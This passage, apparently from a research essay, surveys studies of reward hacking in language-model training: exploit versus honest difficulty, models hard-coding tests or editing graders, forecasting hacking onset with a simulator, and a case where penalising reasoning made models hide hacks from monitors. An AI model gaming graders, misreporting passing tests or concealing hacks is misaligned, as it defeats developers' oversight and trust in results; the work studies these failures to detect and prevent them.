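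Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) hypothesise in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* that a model hacks when the exploit is easier to find than the honest solution. If so, every flawed task has two difficulties: how hard it is to solve honestly and how hard it is to exploit. Benchmark tables usually mix the two because they record only whether the grader accepted the result. A task that a model solves honestly in 40% of attempts gets the same score as one that it solves honestly in 10% and hacks in 30%.

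### One task with two routes to reward

A simple calculation shows why the honest difficulty should matter even if the exploit stays the same. Many training runs maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's distribution of outputs differs from the base model's. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the known solution to this problem:

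new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Every accepted rollout has a reward of 1, so its probability grows by the same factor whether it is honest or a hack. The ratio of hacks to honest solutions therefore stays at its starting value, while failures become less likely.

Suppose the base model finds the exploit in 4% of attempts on both a hard task and an easy one, and β is 0.2, so e^(1/β) is about 148.

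| | Honest | Exploit | Failure | Exploits among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, before training | 2% | 4% | 94% | 67% |
| Hard task, after training | 30% | 60% | 10% | 67% |
| Easy task, before training | 60% | 4% | 36% | 6% |
| Easy task, after training | 93% | 6% | 0.4% | 6% |

The same exploit becomes the model's usual behaviour on the hard task and stays rare on the easy one. A developer who looked only at the starting exploit rate would expect the same result on both.

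### What the calculation leaves out

The ratio of exploits to honest solutions stays fixed only if both earn equal reward. If the exploit earned 0.5 on average, training with β = 0.2 would make it about 12 times rarer relative to honest solutions. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which a flaw that gave reward half the time did not spread.

Real training may also fail to reach the optimum. Some developers drop the KL penalty, and Dymetman points out that the reward alone then doesn't favor one mixture of accepted outputs over another. A model that always hacks earns the same reward as one that always solves the task. Even with a penalty, a real network can't represent every distribution, and Dymetman argues that weakening the penalty then tends to concentrate the model on a few accepted outputs instead of preserving their ratios.

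Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reach a similar conclusion for GRPO and two related algorithms. They define a strategy as a set of rollouts that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, and prove under certain assumptions that nearly all the probability ends up on one strategy per problem. Their experiments cover different ways of solving a problem, not exploits. If the result carries over to exploits, a task that starts with two exploits for every honest solution could end up with almost only exploits or almost none.

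Which approach training favors could depend on how reliably each one works. Suppose training can change how often the model tries each approach but can't single out the honest attempts that work. Before training on the hard task, the model tries the honest approach 96% of the time and succeeds in about 2% of those attempts, while the exploit works every time. With β = 0.2, the optimum is now to try the exploit in 85% of attempts, and exploits make up more than 99% of successes. On the easy task they make up about 30%, compared with 6% in the table. Hacking is still a greater danger on the hard task, but it is worse on both tasks than the fixed ratio would imply.

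A model may never learn to use a very rare exploit, because training can only reinforce what the model tries. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two runs in which the model did not discover the flaw within the normal training time. One flaw favoured a tone, and the other a format, that was uncommon in answers to that kind of task.

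Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe how the mixture changes during training when there is no KL penalty. The hacked share of accepted rollouts, q, grows whenever

leakage + q × d² > 0

Here d is the distance between the direction of training that favours hacks and the direction that favours correct rollouts. The term q × d² is never negative and grows with q, so hacks can reinforce themselves once they are common. Leakage is positive if changes that make correct rollouts more likely than rejected ones also make hacks more likely than correct ones. For example, learning to read more of a repository might help a model repair code but help it even more to find flaws in the tests. Leakage can also be negative, in which case the hacked share may shrink.

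Reward can therefore rise while real performance falls. If the grader accepts 50% of rollouts and 10% of those are hacks, the model is correct 45% of the time. If acceptance rises to 60% and the share of hacks among accepted rollouts rises to 30%, the model is correct only 42% of the time. This cannot happen in the KL calculation, because honest solutions become more common on every task.

The calculation's largest omission is transfer between tasks. It treats each task as if the model trained on it alone, but a model that learns to exploit one grader may start to exploit others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game code rewards raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code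 gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Hacking learned on other tasks could transfer to easy tasks, which otherwise seem protected from it. If training on tasks like C made exploits ten times more common relative to honest solutions on the easy task, exploits would make up 40% of successes there instead of 6%. A forecast for one task therefore depends on which other tasks are in the training set.

### Released models on harder tasks

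Tests of released models show how their existing tendency to hack changes with difficulty, without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in three text games so that a program could tell exactly when a model used one. The flaws were a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code. The games were Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Each had five difficulty levels, ranging from six guesses to two in Wordle, from three disks to seven in Tower of Hanoi, and from 5 random moves at the start to 50 in the 15-puzzle.

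Five models played each version ten times, and most of them hacked more often as the games got harder. With so few runs, the standard error of a single rate can be as high as 16 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one comparison. Roth and colleagues also counted opening the solution file as a hack, although a model might open it just to see what it contains. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered every model's hacking rate but didn't eliminate hacking.

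Roth and colleagues then varied the exploit's difficulty instead. They put the Wordle solution in a file that was harder to find or read at each of six levels, and ran each model 30 times per level. At the easiest level the instructions gave the file's location, and at the hardest the file was encrypted and placed among many decoys. Models hacked less as the solution became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time when the instructions gave the location, and never when they would have had to look for the file.

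Thaman found that making honest work harder had the same effect on longer tasks involving data processing, log analysis and code optimisation. The hard variants had two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks, but the same available exploits. The median successful honest run took 12 tool calls on standard variants and 23 on hard ones.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
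|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The hacking rate rose on harder tasks for all 13 models that Thaman tested. For models with no hacks on easy tasks, the increases are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but an increase in all 13 models would be very unlikely by chance. A model that doesn't hack on easy tasks may therefore still hack on hard ones. The size of the increase is hard to predict from these results, since the rate rose more than fourfold for GPT-4o but only 1.6-fold for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

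Honest work may become hard enough to encourage hacking for reasons beyond length. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the model couldn't check for itself. Stricter checks and less access to files made exploits harder and cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

These rates also reflect earlier training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but only R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning straight from the base model. On the same tasks, V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

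### Hacking learned during training

Wang and colleagues tested how an exploit's difficulty affects learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer, either directly or as a calculation of one, two or three steps. With the direct version, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step in the calculation slowed learning, but every version ended with a reward close to 1.0.

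Honest solutions alone would probably not have earned that much reward, so the model seems to have learned even the hardest of these exploits. Making the exploit harder delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. All the versions were still fairly easy, though, and Wang and colleagues did not vary how hard the tasks were to solve honestly. The experiment therefore supports only half of their hypothesis.

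In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a game in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could also change the problem or the program that checked their answers. Only two of the eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the game, even though they could have hacked it in the same ways.

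Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had sometimes used when it couldn't find a real solution. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in over 96% of attempts, and their honest performance fell. That fall contradicts the KL calculation, in which honest solutions always become more common. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked.

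A model's initial tendency to hack affected how hacking developed during reinforcement learning. Three smaller models, fine-tuned on 2,000 examples in each run, began hacking sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks than when 5% were. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. But Deng and colleagues compared training recipes and found that a higher initial hacking rate doesn't always make hacking take over sooner.

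The hacking also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, the share that were hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had learned to tamper with the problem or its checker in the number game, but on HumanEval they wrote code that fitted only the visible tests. They seem to have carried over a general tendency to exploit graders rather than one technique.

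### Fewer hacks on harder LeetCode problems

Khalifa and colleagues also tested the trained models on LeetCode problems, which are harder than those in HumanEval. If hacking always increased with difficulty, the rates should have been higher. They were lower for all three models:

| Model | Hacked share of passes, HumanEval | Hacked share of passes, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
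| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

They suggest that the harder problems also made hacks harder to carry out. A model with two difficulties per task can represent this. Let θ be the model's ability to solve tasks and b the honest difficulty, as before. Let φ be its tendency to find and use exploits, and x the exploit's difficulty. An attempt can then end in three ways, with these relative weights:

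honest solution: e^(θ − b)

exploit: e^(φ − x)

failure: 1

Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities, and the balance between the two routes is

log(exploits / honest solutions) = (φ − x) − (θ − b)

With θ and φ both set to 0, the model gives the following rates:

| Change | b | x | Honest | Exploit | Exploits among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 3 | 49% | 2.4% | 5% |
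| Harder honest work | 3 | 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 50% |
| Harder exploit | 0 | 5 | 50% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Both harder, the exploit more so | 2 | 6 | 12% | 0.2% | 2% |

Honest work is harder in the harder games and Thaman's hard variants, while the exploit is harder with hidden solution files and Thaman's stricter checks. LeetCode would correspond to the last row. Under this model, exploit difficulty would have to rise 0.6 to 1.8 logits more than honest difficulty from HumanEval to LeetCode, depending on which of the three models one uses.

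This explanation of the LeetCode result is plausible but untested. The models saw up to three tests per problem on both benchmarks, so it isn't obvious why fitting code to those tests should be much harder on LeetCode. The benchmarks also differ in wording, problem type and perhaps how familiar they were to the models. Another language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

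The two-difficulty model can also fit almost any result after the fact if x can take any value. A proper test would measure the exploit's difficulty separately, for example by asking another model to look for flaws and counting the attempts it needs. Researchers could then vary both difficulties in the same set of tasks and check whether the formula predicts the balance. Roth and colleagues varied them in separate experiments, so their results don't show how the two combine.

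Giving each model a single exploit tendency φ is probably too simple as well. In Roth and colleagues' full benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini never read hidden solutions but used planted bugs in 40% of runs. Grok 4.1 Fast read the solutions in 56% of runs and used the bugs in 32%. No single φ per model can rank these two models correctly for both kinds of flaw.

### An internal signal that a task is going badly

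The formula also assumes that a model's tendency to hack stays constant during an attempt. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (*Breaking Bad*, 2026) found evidence that it can rise as failures accumulate. They had three models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, with no examples of hacking. For each model, they used the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story as a "going badly" signal, and tracked it while the model worked on coding tasks.

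On an impossible task with contradictory tests, the signal in Qwen3.6-27B rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the model's internal state during the ten turns before a hack. In runs without a hack, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise distinguished 48 hacking runs from 48 others with an AUC of 0.77. No fixed level of the signal reliably indicated a hack, since 73% of the runs without a hack reached the typical level for a hack at some point.

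Gemma-4-31B showed a weaker version of the pattern on the impossible task, but no gradual rise on a set of business assignments with ambiguous rules about cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished hacks from honest successes but not from honest failures, so a monitor based on it would raise many false alarms.

Changing the signal also changed behaviour. Subtracting a moderate amount of it from Qwen's internal state cut hacking on one task from 97% to 39%, mostly because the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much eliminated hacking on that task, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. Adding the signal on another task raised hacking from 41% to 87%. Subtracting it also reduced hacking in GPT-OSS and, on the impossible task, in Gemma.

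These interventions were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, so the signal probably explains only part of ordinary hacking. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also used only one or two tasks per model. Still, the results suggest the two routes are not independent. Harder honest work leaves more attempts in which the model hasn't yet succeeded, and those failures may also make it more willing to hack. If so, a fixed φ would underestimate hacking on long, difficult tasks.

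### Hacked passes in the difficulty scale

The task with 10% honest solutions and 30% undetected hacks has a recorded pass rate of 40%, or log-odds of −0.41. The honest rate of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, so the task looks about 1.8 logits easier than it is.

The error depends on the honest pass rate as well as on the number of hacks:

| Honest passes | Hacked passes | Recorded pass rate | Task looks easier by |
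|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 64% | 0.2 logits |
| 10% | 4% | 14% | 0.4 logits |
| 2% | 4% | 6% | 1.1 logits |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 1.8 logits |

The same number of hacks distorts difficulty estimates most on tasks that are hardest to solve honestly, and models may hack those tasks more often too. Task C is the extreme case, since no model has solved it. If the newest model hacked it in 5% of attempts, the software would estimate its difficulty at 2.9 logits above the model's ability. The developer would wrongly conclude that the task was hard but solvable and expect training to help.

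Hacks can inflate measured gains, as described earlier, and they also distort estimates of the models' abilities. A model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero would get credit for passing tasks with hacks that DeepSeek-V3 did not try. A task would then look easier for models that tend to hack than for those that don't, even if the honest work were equally hard for both.

More data from the same grader can't correct this. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish hacks from correct rollouts using the training record alone, because the grader gives both the same reward. Someone has to check a sample of accepted rollouts using other information, such as extra tests or a careful reading of the code. If the developer checks 20 of the passes on the 40% task and finds 15 hacks, the estimated honest pass rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 19%. Checking 100 passes and finding 75 hacks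 would narrow the interval to about 7% to 14%.

The developer must also decide how to record the hacks. Counting them as failures gives an honest pass rate of 10%. Leaving them out gives 10 successes in 70 attempts, or 14%, the kind of rate Roth and colleagues report. The 10% rate is correct if none of the hacked attempts would have succeeded honestly, and the 14% rate is correct if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. If models mostly hack after trying honestly and failing, the true rate is probably closer to 10%.

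## Predicting when hacking takes over a training run

The developer may be willing to train on a flawed task like C if the run stops before hacking takes over. To stop in time, the developer has to forecast the hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

The onset of hacking varies between runs of the same training recipe (the starting model, the tasks and their order, and settings such as the learning rate) because the model's rollouts are random samples. If one run produces a rare exploit at step 5 and another at step 40, training starts to reinforce it at different times. Deng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times with each of eight recipes. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 23.5%, and it was 45% for the recipe that left the most hackable problems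 until last. A useful forecast is therefore a distribution, such as a 20% chance of onset by step 110 and a 50% chance by step 150.

### How often the model hacks before training

The obvious predictor is how often the model already hacks. Jessica Li tested this predictor in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), using Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the grader secretly gave extra reward for one word, which was different in each run.

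| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The more common the word was at the start, the sooner it took over. Words that started above 1% gained log-odds at about the same rate, as a logit scale would suggest. "Midnight" started at −4.1 and "forgotten" at −2.5, and both rose by about 0.22 to 0.23 logits per step until they reached even odds. At that rate, "copper" would have reached even odds in about 25 steps, but it took 45. The extra delay is probably the time the model needed to produce the word often enough. If each step had 128 rollouts, about two thirds of the first steps would have contained no story with "copper", compared with 13% for "midnight".

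The rates of the rarest words are rough. They match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, too few to tell whether "ocean" was really more common than "copper". But "Tuesday" spread despite its very low starting rate. It had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising.

Very rare hacks are also hard to measure. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate their rate by starting a model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, the model exploited the grader in about 0.03% of attempts, but the estimate was 100,000 times lower. Most early exploits came from reasoning with no mention of exploits, so the added text didn't reproduce the way they usually arose.

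The trend in these estimates was more useful, separating all six cases in which an exploit later became common from all ten in which it did not. However, eight of the ten came from models that had not been trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show that the method works during reinforcement learning.

### The same hack on easier and harder tasks

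Li also varied the difficulty of the honest task while keeping "silver" as the rewarded word. The model had to write short texts that followed rules such as using exactly five sentences and no commas.

| How the honest reward worked | Honest reward during training | Hacking onset |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every rule or get nothing | Stuck near 0 | Step 38 |
| Follow only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | Step 47 |
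| Follow any one rule | 1.0 from the start | Step 51 |
| Partial credit for all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | Step 58 |
| Partial credit for seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | Step 77 |

Hacking came sooner when the honest task was too easy or too hard. In both cases, the rollouts in a group earn nearly the same honest reward, so the hidden word accounts for most of the difference in their advantages. When the model can still improve at the task, training can also reinforce better honest performance.

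The result for easy tasks may not apply to a task like C, where a text can follow every rule and also contain "silver", so even a perfect answer earns more with the hack. A model that always repairs the compiler already gets full reward, so it would gain nothing by editing the tests instead.

Prime Intellect reports one onset per condition, so the gap between steps 47 and 51 could easily be chance. So could the more surprising finding that telling the model not to write about metals made the onset earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. Another possible explanation is that the instruction itself made "silver" more likely. A 3-billion-parameter model showed a smaller change in the same direction, from step 66 to step 53.

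### Why a higher starting rate can mean a later onset

Li's result is compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that a higher starting rate can come with a later onset. In the forest stories, only the rewarded word changed, but different starting models also differ in how often they solve problems without hacking, how fast they learn, and how readily a hack learned on one problem spreads to others. The starting rate can therefore matter when these factors are equal and still predict onset poorly when they differ.

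The starting rate doesn't show whether the hack tends to appear in good answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted biases in an AI judge and measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of the hack in successful answers divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones. Higher ratios went with earlier onsets. On instruction-following tasks, hacks with ratios of 0.53, 0.86 and 1.09 had onsets at steps 478, 301 and 116. On health questions, hacks with ratios of 0.57, 0.91 and 1.02 had onsets at steps 460, 91 and 68. Training that reinforces good answers also spreads any hack that often appears in them.

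These are only six runs, and the ratios come from the first 60 steps of training, so a developer could not have known them before training began. The study also defines onset differently, using the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and how common the shortcut is in high-scoring answers. The measured onset can depend heavily on the thresholds. For the run with an onset at step 301, other reasonable thresholds gave onsets as late as step 443.

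How quickly hacking takes over also depends on the model's earlier training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with a flawed grader. The model took 164 steps to reach sustained hacking, which they define as a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row. At step 180 they switched a copy of the model to a correct grader, and its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the flawed grader 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. A model with a 3% hacking rate can therefore already have learned how to exploit the grader.

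### Simulating a training run

Instead of relying on the starting rate, Deng and colleagues simulate the whole run with a small program called SimHack. It does not represent the model's weights. For each training problem, it stores only the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, hacking or other. A simulation works like this:

1. The developer runs the starting model many times on every problem to estimate the three probabilities.
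2. SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules for the first step and draws random outcomes for their rollouts.
3. It gives each outcome a reward and compares it with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It uses the correct and hacking outcomes to update the probabilities for every problem, including those not in this step.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run and records the onset.

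Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onsets. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

new shift = old shift + η × (A × old shift + b)

The shift is how much the log-odds of a behaviour relative to "other" have changed since the start of training. Each problem has one shift for correct solutions and one for hacks. The learning rate sets η, while A and b depend on which rollouts earned reward in this step. The term b adds to the log-odds directly, and A magnifies or shrinks the existing shift.

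Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, solves it once, hacks it once and fails the other 14. The solution and the hack earn the same reward, so each has an advantage of about +2.6. The hack also affects a problem that the model did not attempt in this step. That problem started with 5% correct solutions and 1% hacks, and earlier steps have given hacking a shift of 1, raising its rate to 2.7%. If η is 1, A is 0.05 and b is 0.15, the shift grows to 1 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 1.2, and the hacking rate rises to 3.2%.

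SimHack estimates these effects from reference runs, which are completed training runs with a record of every rollout's outcome. It chooses the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. With 992 problems, there are almost a million possible effects of one problem on another, too many to estimate separately. SimHack therefore gives each problem short lists of numbers that describe its influence on other problems and their influence on it. The fitted numbers can be reused for a new recipe with a different problem order, learning rate or number of rollouts.

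### Testing the simulation on a larger model

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs covering 33 recipes, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models solved LeetCode programming problems, and the grading had one of two loopholes. In the first, the grader called a test function that the prompt named but did not show, so the model could write its own version that accepted anything. In the second, the grader accepted any program that passed the examples in the prompt, so the model could hard-code those answers.

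The main test used the first loophole. SimHack learned from ten runs of the small model, all with the same recipe, and predicted when hacking would begin for eight recipes on the larger model. The method it was compared with used five real runs of each recipe, and both methods had to predict when hacking would begin in the other five.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
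| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the early end of the distribution | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation can beat real runs of the same recipe because the median of five runs is noisy, while SimHack draws on thousands of recorded outcomes per run and simulates each recipe 100 times. Ranking these eight recipes by their starting hacking rate would have been impossible, because they all began with the same model.

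Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. Its runs probably never reached onset, in which case the scoring rule records the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's error is 12.9% and the other method's is 26.9%, so SimHack is still more accurate. A rank correlation from only eight recipes is quite uncertain.

SimHack's results are weaker in the last row of the table, which scores predictions of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset and penalizes late predictions more than early ones. Developers need roughly this kind of prediction to choose a safe stopping point. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs overall, and it was worse on three of the seven recipes with a nonzero loss.

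### The order of tasks and the number of rollouts

Training on easy problems first and hard ones later, as many developers do, led to earlier hacking in these experiments than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are concentrated at the end of the run. Correct solutions to those problems are rare, so they offer little competition to a hack the model has already found. This fits the two-difficulty account in the previous section, but the balance between solving and hacking also depends on when the model trains on each task.

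The onset also came earlier with more rollouts per problem. If the model hacks a problem in 1% of attempts, 16 rollouts have a 15% chance of including a hack, and 64 have a 47% chance. But part of this effect comes from measuring the onset in steps. A step with 64 rollouts per problem contains four times as many attempts as one with 16, so hacking could take over at an earlier step without needing fewer attempts.

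The developer could use such forecasts to choose a task order. Deng and colleagues simulated a collection of orders, some designed by hand to delay hacking, and picked four of the hand-designed ones for real training. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. The share of correct, unhacked solutions before the onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

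The simulation probably helped, since its predicted onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the real ones across the eight orders. But Deng and colleagues did not report real runs of the hand-made orders that the simulation rejected. Those orders might also have delayed hacking, so the 96.6% measures the combined effect of human design and selection by the simulation.

SimHack can also help developers choose which problems to repair first. With the second loophole, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common before training, while obvious hard-coding was much rarer. But hard-coding eventually took over. The problem with the strongest estimated influence on others was about colouring a grid, and the model's program for it returned the three example answers and 0 for every other input. A developer who repaired the most frequently hacked problems first might leave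 a problem like this one in the training set.

### Updating the forecast during a run

Once training has started, the developer can look for signs that the onset of hacking is close. Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed grader but failed the real tests. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and what flaw made that possible. Their score is the share of programs for which two AI judges rated all three answers highly.

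The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also helped predict later hacking better than the current hacking rate alone. Among checkpoints that hacked in less than 5% of attempts, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. Over the same interval, checkpoints that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low score reached only 25%.

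This gives the developer time to stop a run or repair the grader, but not to choose a recipe before paying for the run. The researchers picked the 0.35 threshold to describe their results, so it may not suit another model. The programs in the set used three known exploits, so a developer would have to know about a flaw before building the test.

### Hacks that the detector misses

Every measured onset depends on the detector that counts the hacks, and training can change what a detector picks up. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a clear example at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, and appear in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026)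 quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model was hacking less. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the 61% drop.

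If the number of hacks had risen by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the model would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. A detector that relied on the reasoning would have recorded a 10% fall, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. It would also have dated the onset too late, because if it missed 36.4% of hacks, the measured rate would not reach 50% until the true rate was 79%.

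SimHack's labels are safer from this problem because they come from running the model's code, but they can still miss hacks. For the second loophole, a program counts as a hack only if it passes all the examples and none of the other tests. A program that hard-codes the examples but passes one other test by luck counts as "other". SimHack would then forecast when detected hacking will become widespread, which could be later than when actual hacking does.

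### What this forecast needs

A table of benchmark results contains little of what SimHack uses:

| SimHack needs | In a table of benchmark results? |
|---|---|
| How often the starting model solves each task honestly | Roughly, if it made many attempts and someone has removed the hacked passes |
| How often it hacks each task | No, because hacks look like ordinary passes |
| How reward on one task changes behaviour on others | No |
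| The task order, rollouts per task and learning rate | No, but the developer knows them |

The third row is the hardest to fill because only completed training runs provide the information it needs. The same is true of gains, which an existing checkpoint predicted better than anything measured before training. A difficulty scale could help with the first row at most.

The runs also have to use the same tasks. SimHack estimates each problem's influence separately, so it cannot predict anything about task E, the memory leak that no model has tried. Deng and colleagues tested SimHack only on short programming problems, with models of up to 4 billion parameters and two loopholes they had built themselves. A larger model might find a third loophole, which would be missing from both the reference runs and the detector.

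The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so they used less compute than testing three recipes directly. Estimating the starting probabilities takes additional compute. Deng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts on each of the 992 problems, or about a million rollouts, roughly twenty times as many as in an average training run of the larger model. They had to do this only once per starting model, and fewer attempts might be enough.

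To forecast the onset of hacking on the five hundred tasks, the developer would therefore have to train a smaller model on them several times with the same flawed graders, and label the hacks in every run. For task C, those runs would show whether the smaller model ever edits the compiler's tests. If it never does, SimHack would have no examples to learn from about how that hack spreads.
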